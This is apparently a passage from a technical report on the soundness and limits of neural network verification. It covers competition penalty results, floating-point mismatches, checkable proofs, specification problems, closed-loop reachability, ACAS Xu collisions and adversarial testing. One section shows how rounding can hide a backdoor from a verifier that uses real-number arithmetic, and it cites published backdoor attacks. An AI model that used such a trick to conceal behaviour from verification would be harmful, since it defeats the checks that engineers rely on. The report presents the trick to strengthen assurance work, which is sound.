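Sometimes the cause is a programming error. In the earlier example with two ReLUs, one case relied on the upper line z/2 + 1. If a programmer mistakenly used the lower line z/2 there, the verifier would compute a maximum of 1 for that case, although y reaches 2. The program wouldn't crash, and it would probably finish sooner than a correct one because bounds that are too low would let it settle cases early.

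Rounding inside the verifier can also make its answer wrong. Most verifiers use 32-bit floating point, which keeps about seven significant digits and rounds after every operation. It rounds 2.5000001 to 2.5, so a network whose output reaches 2.5000001 could pass a check that it never exceeds 2.5. A tool can avoid this by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down. PyRAT's developers say that it is sound in floating point when it runs on a CPU, but they make no such claim for its GPU mode.

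Even a verifier with neither fault can mislead, because it usually reasons about real numbers while the product runs floating-point code.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues penalised eight of the thirteen tools at least once on the main track. Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v had no penalties.

| Tool | Penalties | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | All 17 benchmarks with results, 661 of them on safeNLP |
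| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), malware classification (2), ACAS Xu (1), control certificates (1) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The published penalty counts combine wrong answers with missing or invalid counterexamples, so not every penalty is a false proof. Agate's developer, David Shriver, describes the tool as unfinished and reports a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Agate got no credit for any counterexample, so this bug probably explains most of its 955 penalties. The other seven tools had 180 penalties in total.

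NeuralSAT received 86 penalties of 150 points each on safeNLP, which cancelled all the points it had earned from 963 correct answers there. Without those penalties, it would have finished third overall instead of fourth, by about one point.

Most of the instances have no known right answer. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept the answer of the tool that reports a counterexample only if that counterexample is valid. A tool that reports a false proof therefore loses points only if another tool finds an input that refutes it, and otherwise earns the same 10 points as for a correct proof.

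SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs it can reach, and reports a proof if none of them violates the property. This is testing, and its developer calls the answers "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers still credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and penalised it only twice. On the image-generation benchmark, they credited it with nine proofs, one more than either alpha-beta-CROWN or Vibecheck. Under the scoring rules, reporting a proof gains points on average whenever the chance of refutation is below one in 16, a threshold far too lenient for a safety case.

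The same problem affects ACT's 200 unconfirmed proofs on the transformer benchmark. ACT incurred penalties on seven of the eight false properties in the distribution-shift benchmark. These penalties are a reason to doubt the 200 proofs, although the published counts don't show whether ACT gave false proofs or bad counterexamples.

### The 2026 rule on numerical tolerance

Checking a counterexample also involves rounding. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the conditions by less than a fixed tolerance. Suppose a counterexample must make the output reach 1, and the network's true maximum is 0.99995. One tool could correctly prove that the output stays below 1, while another returned the input that gives 0.99995, and both answers would count as right.

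In 2026 the organisers required the input of each claimed counterexample to satisfy its conditions exactly. They checked the output by running the input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks. If the output also met its conditions exactly, the counterexample was valid and could refute another tool's proof. If the output missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to penalise other tools. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference run is itself a floating-point calculation and borderline cases could come out differently on other software.

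### Benchmarks with planted answers

A verifier can be tested on problems built to have a known answer. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes how to plant counterexamples in a network by choosing some inputs, then training the network to get those inputs wrong and nearly everything around them right. The planted inputs need to be hard to find because a verifier that finds one in its opening search stops there, without running its proof code. The original set has 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, and the benchmark's developers can keep the answers from the people who build verifiers.

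Every instance in the 2025 competition's version of this benchmark had a counterexample, so Kaulen and colleagues could treat any reported proof as a likely bug. The 2026 version seems to include true properties too, since five tools each got credit for 14 proofs. That makes it a better test, because developers who know that every property is false can stop their tools from reporting proofs. The planted counterexamples are hard to find. alpha-beta-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck 39, but NeuralSAT found 13 and PyRAT only seven. alpha-beta-CROWN received its only penalty on this benchmark, which its own team proposed. Without it, the tool would have placed first there.

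Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark, which turns logic formulas into networks, has 50 true properties and 50 false ones. A satisfying assignment makes the first output exactly 1 and the second exactly 0, so it barely qualifies as a counterexample. A verifier whose rounding lowers the bound on the first output to 0.9999999 would reject the counterexample and report the property as proved. This might explain why SuperSimple's 14 penalties all came from this benchmark, though Ladner and colleagues do not give a cause.

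The theory can contain mistakes too. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports an error in the published hardness proof that inspired the encoding. The proof's condition was supposed to keep every input close to 0 or 1, but every input between 0 and 1 satisfies it. The benchmark uses a different condition that works.

Planted problems can reveal bugs only in the parts of a verifier's code that they run. SAT ReLU networks have a single hidden layer, so a verifier could solve all 100 instances and still have a bug in its code for convolutions or softmax.

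### The model and the code that runs

A function's code can behave differently from its formula. SoftSign, which some networks use in place of ReLU, has the formula x/(1 + |x|), which always rises as x rises. But Manino and colleagues found that in 32-bit C code, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives a lower output, 0.93749994. A proof from the formula that SoftSign never falls therefore doesn't hold for the code.

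The order of the operations also affects the result. In 32-bit floating point, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that ONNX, the file format most verifiers read, does not specify this order. Software that runs the network may merge layers, split the work across processors, or choose between several convolution algorithms, so the same file can give different outputs on different machines. The ONNX file is also usually converted from the original network, and most conversion software is unverified.

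A malicious designer could exploit the rounding. Let x be the brightness of a pixel, between 0 and 1, and suppose part of the network calculates

x − (ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216).

With real numbers, the large constants cancel and the result is always 0. In 32-bit floating point, the sum rounds back to 16,777,216, the expression in brackets becomes 0, and the result is x. If the designer gives this result a large weight, one bright pixel can change the network's decision. A verifier that uses real-number arithmetic still proves that the pixel has no effect.

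This is a simplified illustration, but researchers have published working attacks, and Cordeiro and colleagues describe two. Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors that go undetected if the analysis ignores numerical precision. Jia and Rinard's algorithm searches for a floating-point input that violates a property already proven for real numbers. Backdoors mainly concern projects that get their networks from a supplier. Jia and Rinard's result matters to any project whose properties hold by only a tiny margin.

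A verifier can also be wrong when it reports that a property is false. Manino and colleagues translated two older competition benchmarks into C and reran the known counterexamples for 208 false properties. For two of those properties, none of the counterexamples violated the property in the C code.

### Verifying the C code directly

One way to close the gap is to verify the program that runs. General software verifiers do this for C code, including its floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 small C programs that range from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each contains an assertion, which holds in 450 programs and fails in 462.

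They established the expected answers for functions of one variable by trying every possible 32-bit input. They built other programs so that the answer followed from the construction, as in SAT ReLU. For the networks from the neural network competition, they reran the counterexamples but had to trust the verifiers about the properties that were supposed to be true. Each tool got 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program, with the settings its developers had chosen for the 2024 software verification competition.

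| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | False proofs | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of the programs and a wrong one on 3 per cent. Most of the errors were false alarms, which waste time but do not hide a fault. False proofs are worse. Of the 34 programs PeSCo declared safe, 10 were unsafe, all of them SAT ReLU networks.

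Size was the main obstacle. The average tool correctly solved 42 per cent of the programs containing a single layer, but only 3 per cent of those with reinforcement-learning networks. Mathematical functions such as the exponential also caused problems, because C leaves their exact rounding to the system. Supplying the source code of a mathematical library removed nearly all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong answers on the affected programs, but most of CPAChecker's and PeSCo's answers were wrong with the same library.

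ESBMC's 2022 and 2023 versions implemented one algorithm incorrectly, and nobody noticed until the first edition of NeuroCodeBench came out. The number of wrong verdicts then fell from 295 to zero. The 2025 version solved 231 programs, compared with 162 for the 2024 version, but got ten wrong. The 2026 version got none wrong but solved only 114. All the paper's authors help develop ESBMC, though they say they did not change it for the study. Software verification of whole networks is at about level 3 on NASA's readiness scale, because the tools work on components but fail on nearly all realistic networks.

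### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also output a proof of its answer for a second, much simpler program to check. The project then has to trust the checker instead of the verifier, and the checker is easier to inspect, or even to prove correct, because it is short.

The earlier two-ReLU network, with y never exceeding 2.5, shows what such a proof contains. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the verifier needed three cases:

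- If x1 + x2 is negative or zero, then y ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. Adding half of "x1 ≤ 1" and half of "−x2 ≤ 1" gives y ≤ 2.
- If x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both positive, then y = 2x1. Doubling "x1 ≤ 1" gives y ≤ 2.
- If x1 + x2 is positive and x1 − x2 is not, then y = x1 + x2. Adding "x1 ≤ 1" and "x2 ≤ 1" gives y ≤ 2.

The proof is the list of cases and the multipliers for each: a half and a half for the first, 2 for the second, and 1 and 1 for the third. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The checker confirms that the cases cover every input, that the relaxed line in the first case is valid, and that the sums come out as claimed. It can be much simpler than the verifier because it does not have to search.

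Marabou can produce proofs of this kind. Its built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating point, so it has rounding errors of its own. Researchers have also written a separate checker in Imandra, a language for writing programs and proving things about them. This checker uses exact arithmetic, which Cordeiro and colleagues say limits its speed. The proof needs an entry for every case, so a property that takes a million cases has a very long proof. The overhead therefore varies between properties, and a project would need to time it on its own networks before planning a schedule around it.

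In Cordeiro and colleagues' comparison, Marabou produces these certificates and alpha-beta-CROWN does not. Ladner and colleagues cite newer work on proofs, including some by the NeuralSAT team, but treat requiring tools to submit them as a longer-term goal for the competition. Proof production is at about level 4, because the parts work together in the laboratory but the fastest verifiers mostly don't produce proofs. A checked proof catches bugs and rounding errors inside the verifier, but it covers only the real-number model, so it would still miss the backdoor above.

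### What a project can use now

The easiest precaution is to rerun every counterexample on the product's own code and hardware. This catches false alarms at almost no cost.

A project can also test its verifier before relying on it. SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU are public benchmarks, and the team should run them on the exact verifier version and settings it plans to use. It can also test the verifier on properties that it knows are false for its own network. For example, if the network has produced an output of 0.95 in testing, the team can run the verifier on the property that the output never exceeds 0.94. A reported proof would reveal a bug. Unlike the public benchmarks, this test uses the product's actual layers.

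Running a second verifier is practical because the main tools read the same file formats. It helps most if the two tools share little code. SuperSimple and alpha-beta-CROWN both use the auto_LiRPA library, so a bug in it could make both wrong in the same way. Pairing alpha-beta-CROWN with PyRAT would be safer, although PyRAT is closed source and free only for research. Agreement is also hardest to get on the problems where it would be most useful. Both tools settled every instance on ACAS Xu, but on the transformer benchmark alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123 properties and PyRAT only 70. The project would have to accept the remaining proofs without confirmation from a second tool.

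To allow for differences between the model and the code, a project can prove a stricter property than it needs. If the output must stay below 2.5, the team can prove that it stays below 2.4, then check on many inputs that the real program's outputs differ from the reference model's by far less than 0.1. This check is only a test and could easily miss a deliberate backdoor. For an activation function with one 32-bit input, the team can test all 4.3 billion values on the target chip, as Manino and colleagues did on theirs. A project can also convert the network to integer arithmetic, which gives the same sum in any order as long as nothing overflows. Verifying the converted network requires specialised tools, because alpha-beta-CROWN and Marabou both reason about real numbers.

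Checked proofs are realistic today for small networks that Marabou can handle. For larger networks, a project has to combine the other precautions. Even then, an authority may demand formal tool qualification before it accepts the verifier's output in place of a required test.

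## Why does a proof about the network not show that the system is safe?

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down, even if a second program has checked the proof and it also holds for the product's code. A safety requirement is usually about the physical world, for example that two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other, whereas a property is about a network's numerical inputs and outputs. Turning the requirement into properties is called the specification problem. It is hard because engineers may have no way to describe the inputs that matter, and because a network that behaves acceptably in each run can still steer a system into an accident over many runs.

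### Physical inputs and camera images

The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network are physical quantities, so an engineer can write "if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, do not advise clear of conflict" using limits on those numbers. The limits cover encounters that nobody has recorded, and an aviation expert can check them for errors.

A pedestrian detector has no such inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 brightness values, and no practical set of limits on those values picks out the images that contain a pedestrian. Engineers train a network largely because they cannot write such a rule. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the general problem in terms of the data manifold, which is the set of inputs that a network will encounter in operation. These are usually a small part of all possible inputs, and there is no reason to require anything of the network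 outside them. But nobody usually has a precise mathematical definition of the manifold, so researchers approximate it with a small region around each image in a dataset.

Local robustness became the usual property partly because it addresses a real fault. Szegedy and colleagues had shown that even very accurate image classifiers can change their answer when someone alters the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The property is also convenient, because nobody has to define a pedestrian. A labelled photograph supplies the centre of the region, and a single number ε supplies its size. A dataset of 10,000 labelled photographs therefore yields 10,000 properties, and each region is a box, which suits bound propagation.

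### What local robustness leaves out

A new photograph almost never falls inside one of these boxes. If a pedestrian in a dark coat stands in front of a pale wall and the camera moves by one pixel's width, pixels along the edge of the coat switch from dark to pale, perhaps by 150 of the 255 brightness steps. A typical ε allows a change of two. Raising ε to 150 would bring the shifted photograph into the box, but the box would then also contain a plain grey image, which is within 128 steps of every possible photograph. No network can label every image in a pedestrian's box "pedestrian" and every image in an empty road's box "empty road", because the grey image is in both boxes.

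Certified accuracy gives some information about new images. If a verifier proves robustness for 66 per cent of a random sample of test images, roughly the same share of new images from the same source should be robust too. This is a statistical estimate, and it fails if the source changes. A system could run a verifier on each image as it arrives, if time allowed. Without a label, though, the verifier could only prove that the network's answer is stable, not that it is right.

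Global robustness requires a network to give similar outputs for any two inputs that are close together. A classifier that uses more than one label cannot strictly meet this requirement for its decisions, because the label has to change somewhere, and inputs on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily close. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a newer version that exempts inputs near such a boundary, where the network has little confidence. Even this version requires only consistency, so a network that confidently mistook every child for a traffic cone could still satisfy it.

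### The missing links between training, proof and code

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that neural network verification now lacks programming languages more than algorithms. Training software and verifiers each use their own version of a property, and researchers have found that the two versions can differ even for simple robustness. A team can therefore train a network towards one property and then try to prove a slightly different one.

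They also criticise the first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's property language. A robustness property that can be written in one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for a small greyscale image. The file cannot refer to a dataset, so a project needs a separate script to generate the properties. Users also have to negate each property by hand, because a query describes the counterexample rather than the desired behaviour.

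Another problem is the embedding gap between requirements, which engineers write in metres or as yes-or-no answers, and the scaled numbers a network receives. If 0 stands for "no" and 1 for "yes", the obvious input region is everything from 0 to 1, which includes meaningless values such as 0.97. The verifier may then report a counterexample that could never occur. Listing the permitted values separately would avoid this, but each extra alternative makes verification take much more computation.

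The paper compares eight tools on whether they have precise semantics, address the embedding gap, address the gap between the verified model and the code that runs, produce proof certificates, and support training. None of the eight has all five features, and alpha-beta-CROWN has none. Several of the paper's authors develop Vehicle and CAISAR, two specification languages that do well in the comparison, so the choice of features is not neutral. But any team that moves a property from training to a safety case will run into these gaps. Cordeiro and colleagues recommend precise interfaces between existing tools for now, and eventually want a single language for training, properties and proofs. Either would prevent mistakes in copying a requirement from one tool to another, but the requirement would still lack a definition of a pedestrian.

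### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

Version 2.0 deals with some of these complaints. Daggitt announced it in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (2025), and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind it. A query now declares each network with the type and shape of its inputs and outputs, then lists conditions on them. The format has a formal grammar, a type system and a semantics, so each query stands for one exact mathematical question. Roy and colleagues wrote the whole definition in Agda, a language for machine-checked proofs, to catch inconsistencies.

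Queries can compare two networks or two copies of one, so a project can express global robustness or check a retrained network against its predecessor. Conditions can apply to values inside a network as well as to its outputs. Each query must also state which type of number it uses. If the type is "real", the query's author explicitly allows the verifier to use real-number arithmetic and accepts that the result may not hold for the floating-point code.

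The semantics of the new VNN-LIB format depend on what ONNX models mean, but ONNX has no formal semantics and keeps changing. Roy and colleagues avoid this problem by listing what any network format must supply, such as its number types and the function each model computes, and defining VNN-LIB in terms of that list. Nobody has yet formally defined the items on the list for ONNX. A working group has been developing semantics for part of ONNX since 2024 but has not announced a release date.

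Queries also cannot express a requirement that mixes "for every" with "there is", such as "in every encounter there is some manoeuvre that avoids a collision", because each query only tests whether some input satisfies all the conditions. The grammar cannot refer to a dataset or include equations of motion, and a project needs those equations if the network controls something that moves.

### Computing what a controlled system can do

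A controller's outputs affect its later inputs. When a network turns an aircraft, it computes its next command from measurements taken at a new position. Engineers call this a closed loop. To verify it, a tool needs both the network and a model of the physical system, usually a set of differential equations.

The standard method, reachability analysis, starts from a set of possible initial states. The tool bounds the network's outputs over that set, then uses the system's equations to bound every state the system could reach before the network's next decision. The result becomes the starting set for the next step. If none of these sets overlaps an unsafe region up to the time limit, the system is safe for that long. The sets must contain every reachable state, so they usually contain some unreachable ones too, and the excess carries over into the next step.

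For example, let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane. Once a second, a small network moves the vehicle by

u(x) = 0.5 ReLU(−x) − 0.5 ReLU(x),

which equals −0.5x. The distance halves every second, so a vehicle that starts between −1 and 1 is within 0.001 of the centre after ten seconds.

Interval bounds put u between −0.5 and 0.5 but discard the fact that u always points back towards the centre. The bounds therefore allow the new position x + u to be anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5. The next step starts from that wider interval, and after ten steps the bounds reach nearly 58 in each direction, although the vehicle has almost stopped moving.

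Linear relaxation does better because it bounds u to within 0.25 of −0.5x. The new position is then within 0.25 of 0.5x, which gives bounds of ±0.75. The bounds shrink by a quarter at each step, while the true range halves. After ten steps the bound is 0.056, about 58 times too large.

Closed-loop tools reduce this error by using more flexible shapes, such as polynomials with a small interval added to cover the remaining error. They can also split the initial set into smaller pieces and analyse each separately, but every state variable they split multiplies the number of pieces.

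### The 2026 closed-loop competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly comparison of tools for systems with continuous motion. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives its results for neural controllers. The tools CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach attempted 12 benchmarks, divided into 23 instances. CORA and CROWN-Reach each proved 14 instances and refuted seven. JuliaReach proved 11 and refuted four. immrax attempted only six, proving four and refuting two, but one of its refutations is doubtful because the report's text describes the same instance as verified.

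The networks are small, with at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons. A selection of the benchmarks shows the scale.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another that brakes | 6 | 5 of 20 neurons | 50 | Proved by all four tools |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 3 of 64 | 50 | Proved by CORA and CROWN-Reach |
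| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 30 | Proved by CORA and CROWN-Reach |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 30 | Proved by all four tools |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 | Not solved |

On the docking problem, CORA's simulations looked stable while its computed sets grew out of control. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety rule, which sets the spacecraft's speed limit as a nonlinear function of its distance. Balancing a pole on a cart was also difficult. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 steps. CORA proved that benchmark only after the initial range of each of the four variables was cut to 40 per cent of its original width, which left less than 3 per cent of the original set of starting states.

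Running times varied a great deal even on solved problems. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes to analyze five seconds of flight, while CORA took 33 seconds. Training also affected running time. CORA took 412 seconds for the obstacle-avoiding robot with ordinary training, but two seconds for the version trained on sets of states instead of single points.

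The single pendulum shows why a proof about a network is not enough to show that the system is safe. Three tools proved that the pendulum's controller meets the requirement when it updates the motor 20 times a second. immrax modelled the updates as continuous and found a violation. The network was the same in both cases, and only the timing of its updates to the motor differed.

Eight of the 23 instances concern VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. The full requirement covers every acceleration the pilot might choose at each step, but the tools checked only the case where the pilot always chooses the middle one or the apparently worst one. A collision found this way is genuine, but a proof covers only that pattern of choices. CORA and JuliaReach also needed specially written code for this benchmark.

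The organisers used the same 12 benchmarks in 2025, and the tools solved essentially the same instances both times, although JuliaReach became much faster. Closed-loop verification is at about level 4 on NASA's readiness scale. The parts work together in the laboratory, but on textbook models with narrow starting conditions.

### Collisions with the ACAS Xu networks

The best-known closed-loop failure involves the ACAS Xu networks on which verifiers have proved so many properties. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, investigated whether the networks prevent collisions. (The compression in the title is the replacement of a lookup table by networks about a thousand times smaller.)

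The analysis rests on assumptions that favour the system. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every turn command exactly and at once. A collision means that the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation left, checked once per simulated second. A real system has to cope with much more, so a collision under these assumptions is strong evidence of a fault, but a proof that none occurs would have been weak evidence of safety.

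Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions. They first added a step that rounds the positions, speeds and heading to a grid before the network receives them. The network then has only finitely many possible inputs, so a program can run it on each one instead of computing bounds. They divided the collision states into about 1.27 million pieces. For each piece and each turn command, the equations of motion give the exact set of states one second earlier. The program kept the grid cells where the network would have given that command, then went back another second. If it reached a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, it had found a path from a normal start to a collision. It then replayed the path with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft no longer collided, it tried a finer grid.

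The program usually found a genuine collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back into that path. In another, the network's advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's bearing jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both bearings mean the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran suspect that this caused the failure.

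Random simulation rarely finds such cases. An average of 17 in 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude ended in a collision. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the average was 0.07. In 150 million runs at equal altitude, simulation found no collision in which the system's own aircraft flew faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882. Engineers usually judge collision avoidance by whether it reduces the overall risk, and these collisions may be rare enough for the system to do so. However, an average does not show whether the system causes some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

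Bak and Tran also proved that the rounded system is safe for part of the range, under the same assumptions, when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, around the speed of sound. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It would apply to a product only if the product rounded its inputs in the same way. The collisions come from an early prototype and do not show that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe. They also do not show whether the original lookup table had the same faults.

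### When a partial property is enough

Partial properties are still useful for finding faults. Each of the 47 counterexamples that verifiers found for ACAS Xu shows a network breaking a rule in a particular encounter, and an engineer can examine it without a complete definition of safety. This works as long as the input region contains only situations that can really arise.

A partial property can also be one step in a proof about the whole system. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, demonstrates this with a simulated car on a straight road in a crosswind. The road extends 3 units to either side of its centre line, and the car must never leave it. A sensor measures the car's position with an error of at most 0.25, and the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step. A network reads the current and previous measurements and changes the car's sideways velocity.

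The property they proved about the network is that, whenever both measurements are within 3.25 of the centre,

−1.25 < output + 2 × current measurement − previous measurement < 1.25.

This requirement comes from the physics. If neither the car's velocity nor the wind changed, the next position would be twice the current position minus the previous one. The network's output changes that prediction, and the wind can change it by up to 1. Using measurements in place of true positions adds an error of at most 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The car's next distance from the centre is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3, so it is still on the road. The next measurement must then be within 3.25, and the same argument applies again, so a car that starts safely stays on the road for as long as it drives.

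Vehicle translated the property into two queries, Marabou checked them against the network, and Daggitt and colleagues proved the rest in Agda. No tool had to compute reachable sets, so no error built up over time.

The argument succeeds because the property covers every state that the car can reach and someone proved that it is sufficient. Nobody has given such a proof for the ACAS Xu properties, which cover only selected encounters, and Bak and Tran found collisions that those properties do not rule out. The argument also needs a correct model of the car and a trustworthy limit on the sensor's error. If the sensor were a camera with its own neural network, someone would have to show that its error stays below 0.25 in every road scene, but nobody can specify the set of all road scenes. A project would have to rely instead on tests and statistics, or on runtime assurance, in which a simpler,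 trusted component takes over when the car nears the edge.

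## How mature are testing, statistical bounds and runtime monitoring?

Testing uses a sample of inputs, such as thousands of photographs of road scenes, because nobody can specify the set of all road scenes. People can label the pedestrians in these images without having to define what a pedestrian is. A passed test shows only that the network handles that one input correctly. Statistical methods extend the result to other inputs of the same kind, and runtime methods handle problems while the product is in use.

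### Held-out data and simulation

The most common way to test a network is to run it on held-out data, which are labelled examples the team set aside before training. If the network gets 500 of 10,000 held-out images wrong, its error rate on new images from the same source is about 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4.6 to 5.4 per cent. Almost every machine learning project runs this test, and the method is at level 9 on NASA's readiness scale.

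A weakness of held-out testing is that the test images usually come from the same cameras, towns and months as the training images, so if the training images contain no snow, the test images probably don't either. A team that keeps adjusting its network to improve the held-out score also gradually fits the network to the test data.

Simulation supplies situations that are too rare or too dangerous to collect. The program that places a pedestrian in a scene can also record the correct answer, so nobody has to label the data by hand. For controllers with a few physical inputs, such as ACAS Xu, simulation is ordinary engineering and nearly as mature as held-out testing. It is less mature for networks that process camera images, perhaps level 6, because the network may react to differences between rendered and real images that a person would ignore. Simulation results are weak evidence until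 someone has compared the simulator with recordings from the road.

Random simulation is also slow to find rare faults, such as the collisions that Bak and Tran found in ACAS Xu by searching backwards.

### Searching for adversarial inputs

An adversarial search looks for a small change to an input that makes the network fail. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard photograph in which turning a single pixel green changes the network's output from a red traffic light to a green one.

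The usual algorithm is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's error, then moves every pixel one small step in the direction that increases the error. If a pixel is now more than the limit ε from its original value, the algorithm moves it back to the limit. It repeats these steps tens of times. The search takes about as much computation as a few dozen training steps on one image.

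In *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023) measured how much better this works than random changes. Their three ordinarily trained networks classified house numbers, clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

| Images | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, random noise | Accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95% | 95% | 24% |
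| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 80% | 13% |

A team that tested the first network with random noise would have found almost nothing wrong with it. Piat and colleagues do not give the value of ε, so the table is better evidence of how the two kinds of search compare than of how fragile the networks are.

Adversarial training helps against this kind of search. When Piat and colleagues trained the house-number network on PGD examples, its accuracy rose from 24 to 88 per cent under PGD and fell by only two points on unaltered images. But a network trained to resist one search can still be vulnerable to another. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently published defences and broke or weakened seven of them with better searches.

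A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. If it finds one at distance 0.03 from a photograph, the distance within which the network is safe must be less than 0.03. A formal proof gives a lower limit, a distance within which no failure exists. When both methods are used on the same image, the gap between the two distances is the range in which the network's safety remains unknown.

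Adversarial search is at about level 7. Free libraries implement the main algorithms and run on full-size networks, and an engineer who did not write them can start using them in an afternoon. The main thing missing is an agreed rule for how long to search.

### Neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software often decide when to stop by measuring code coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests have run. This does not work for a neural network, because the code is the same few loops for every input and almost any test runs all of it. Kexin Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017). A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test:

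neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t on some test) / (all neurons).

In one study, all 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, covered only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in three networks. This gave reason to suspect undetected faults in the rest. Researchers have since proposed many variants of this coverage measure, which *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys.

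The first toy network, f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x), shows why full coverage might not reveal a fault. A test at x = 0.1 switches on the second unit, and a test at x = 0.9 switches on both. With a threshold of zero, these two tests give 100 per cent coverage of the hidden units, and both outputs stay within the limit of 0.9, but the tests miss the counterexample at x = 0.95. The fault depends on the sum of the units' outputs, while coverage measures only whether each unit has been on in at least one test.

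Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran the largest direct test of neuron coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified PGD and a second adversarial search by adding a term that favours inputs that switch on more neurons. They varied the strength of that term, the networks and other settings to produce 2,095 test suites containing over 200,000 images. Two of the eight networks steer a car from camera images.

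Harel-Canada and colleagues then checked whether test suites with higher coverage were better. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the share of inputs that fooled the network in only two of 64 results, and the correlation was negative in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural (44 of 64 correlations were negative) and sometimes pushed the network's answers towards a few classes (21 of 64). They warn against using coverage as the goal when generating tests, though they don't call it useless.

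Other studies agree. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports correlations of −0.16 to −0.29 between neuron coverage and the CLEVER score, an estimate of robustness. Sign-Sign coverage, which takes much more computation, measures whether a change of sign in one neuron flips the sign of another in the next layer. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) found a correlation of −0.54 between this measure and the share of adversarial inputs across 200 test sets.

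Early papers nevertheless used coverage-guided tools to find many faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that the adversarial part of the search found them. The experiments by Piat and colleagues fit this explanation. When they added a coverage goal to PGD, the networks' accuracy rose from 24, 7 and 13 per cent to 90, 88 and 79 per cent, so the search nearly stopped finding failures. They gave coverage a large weight, which probably exaggerated the effect. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication study, also found coverage-driven test generation less effective than following the gradients.

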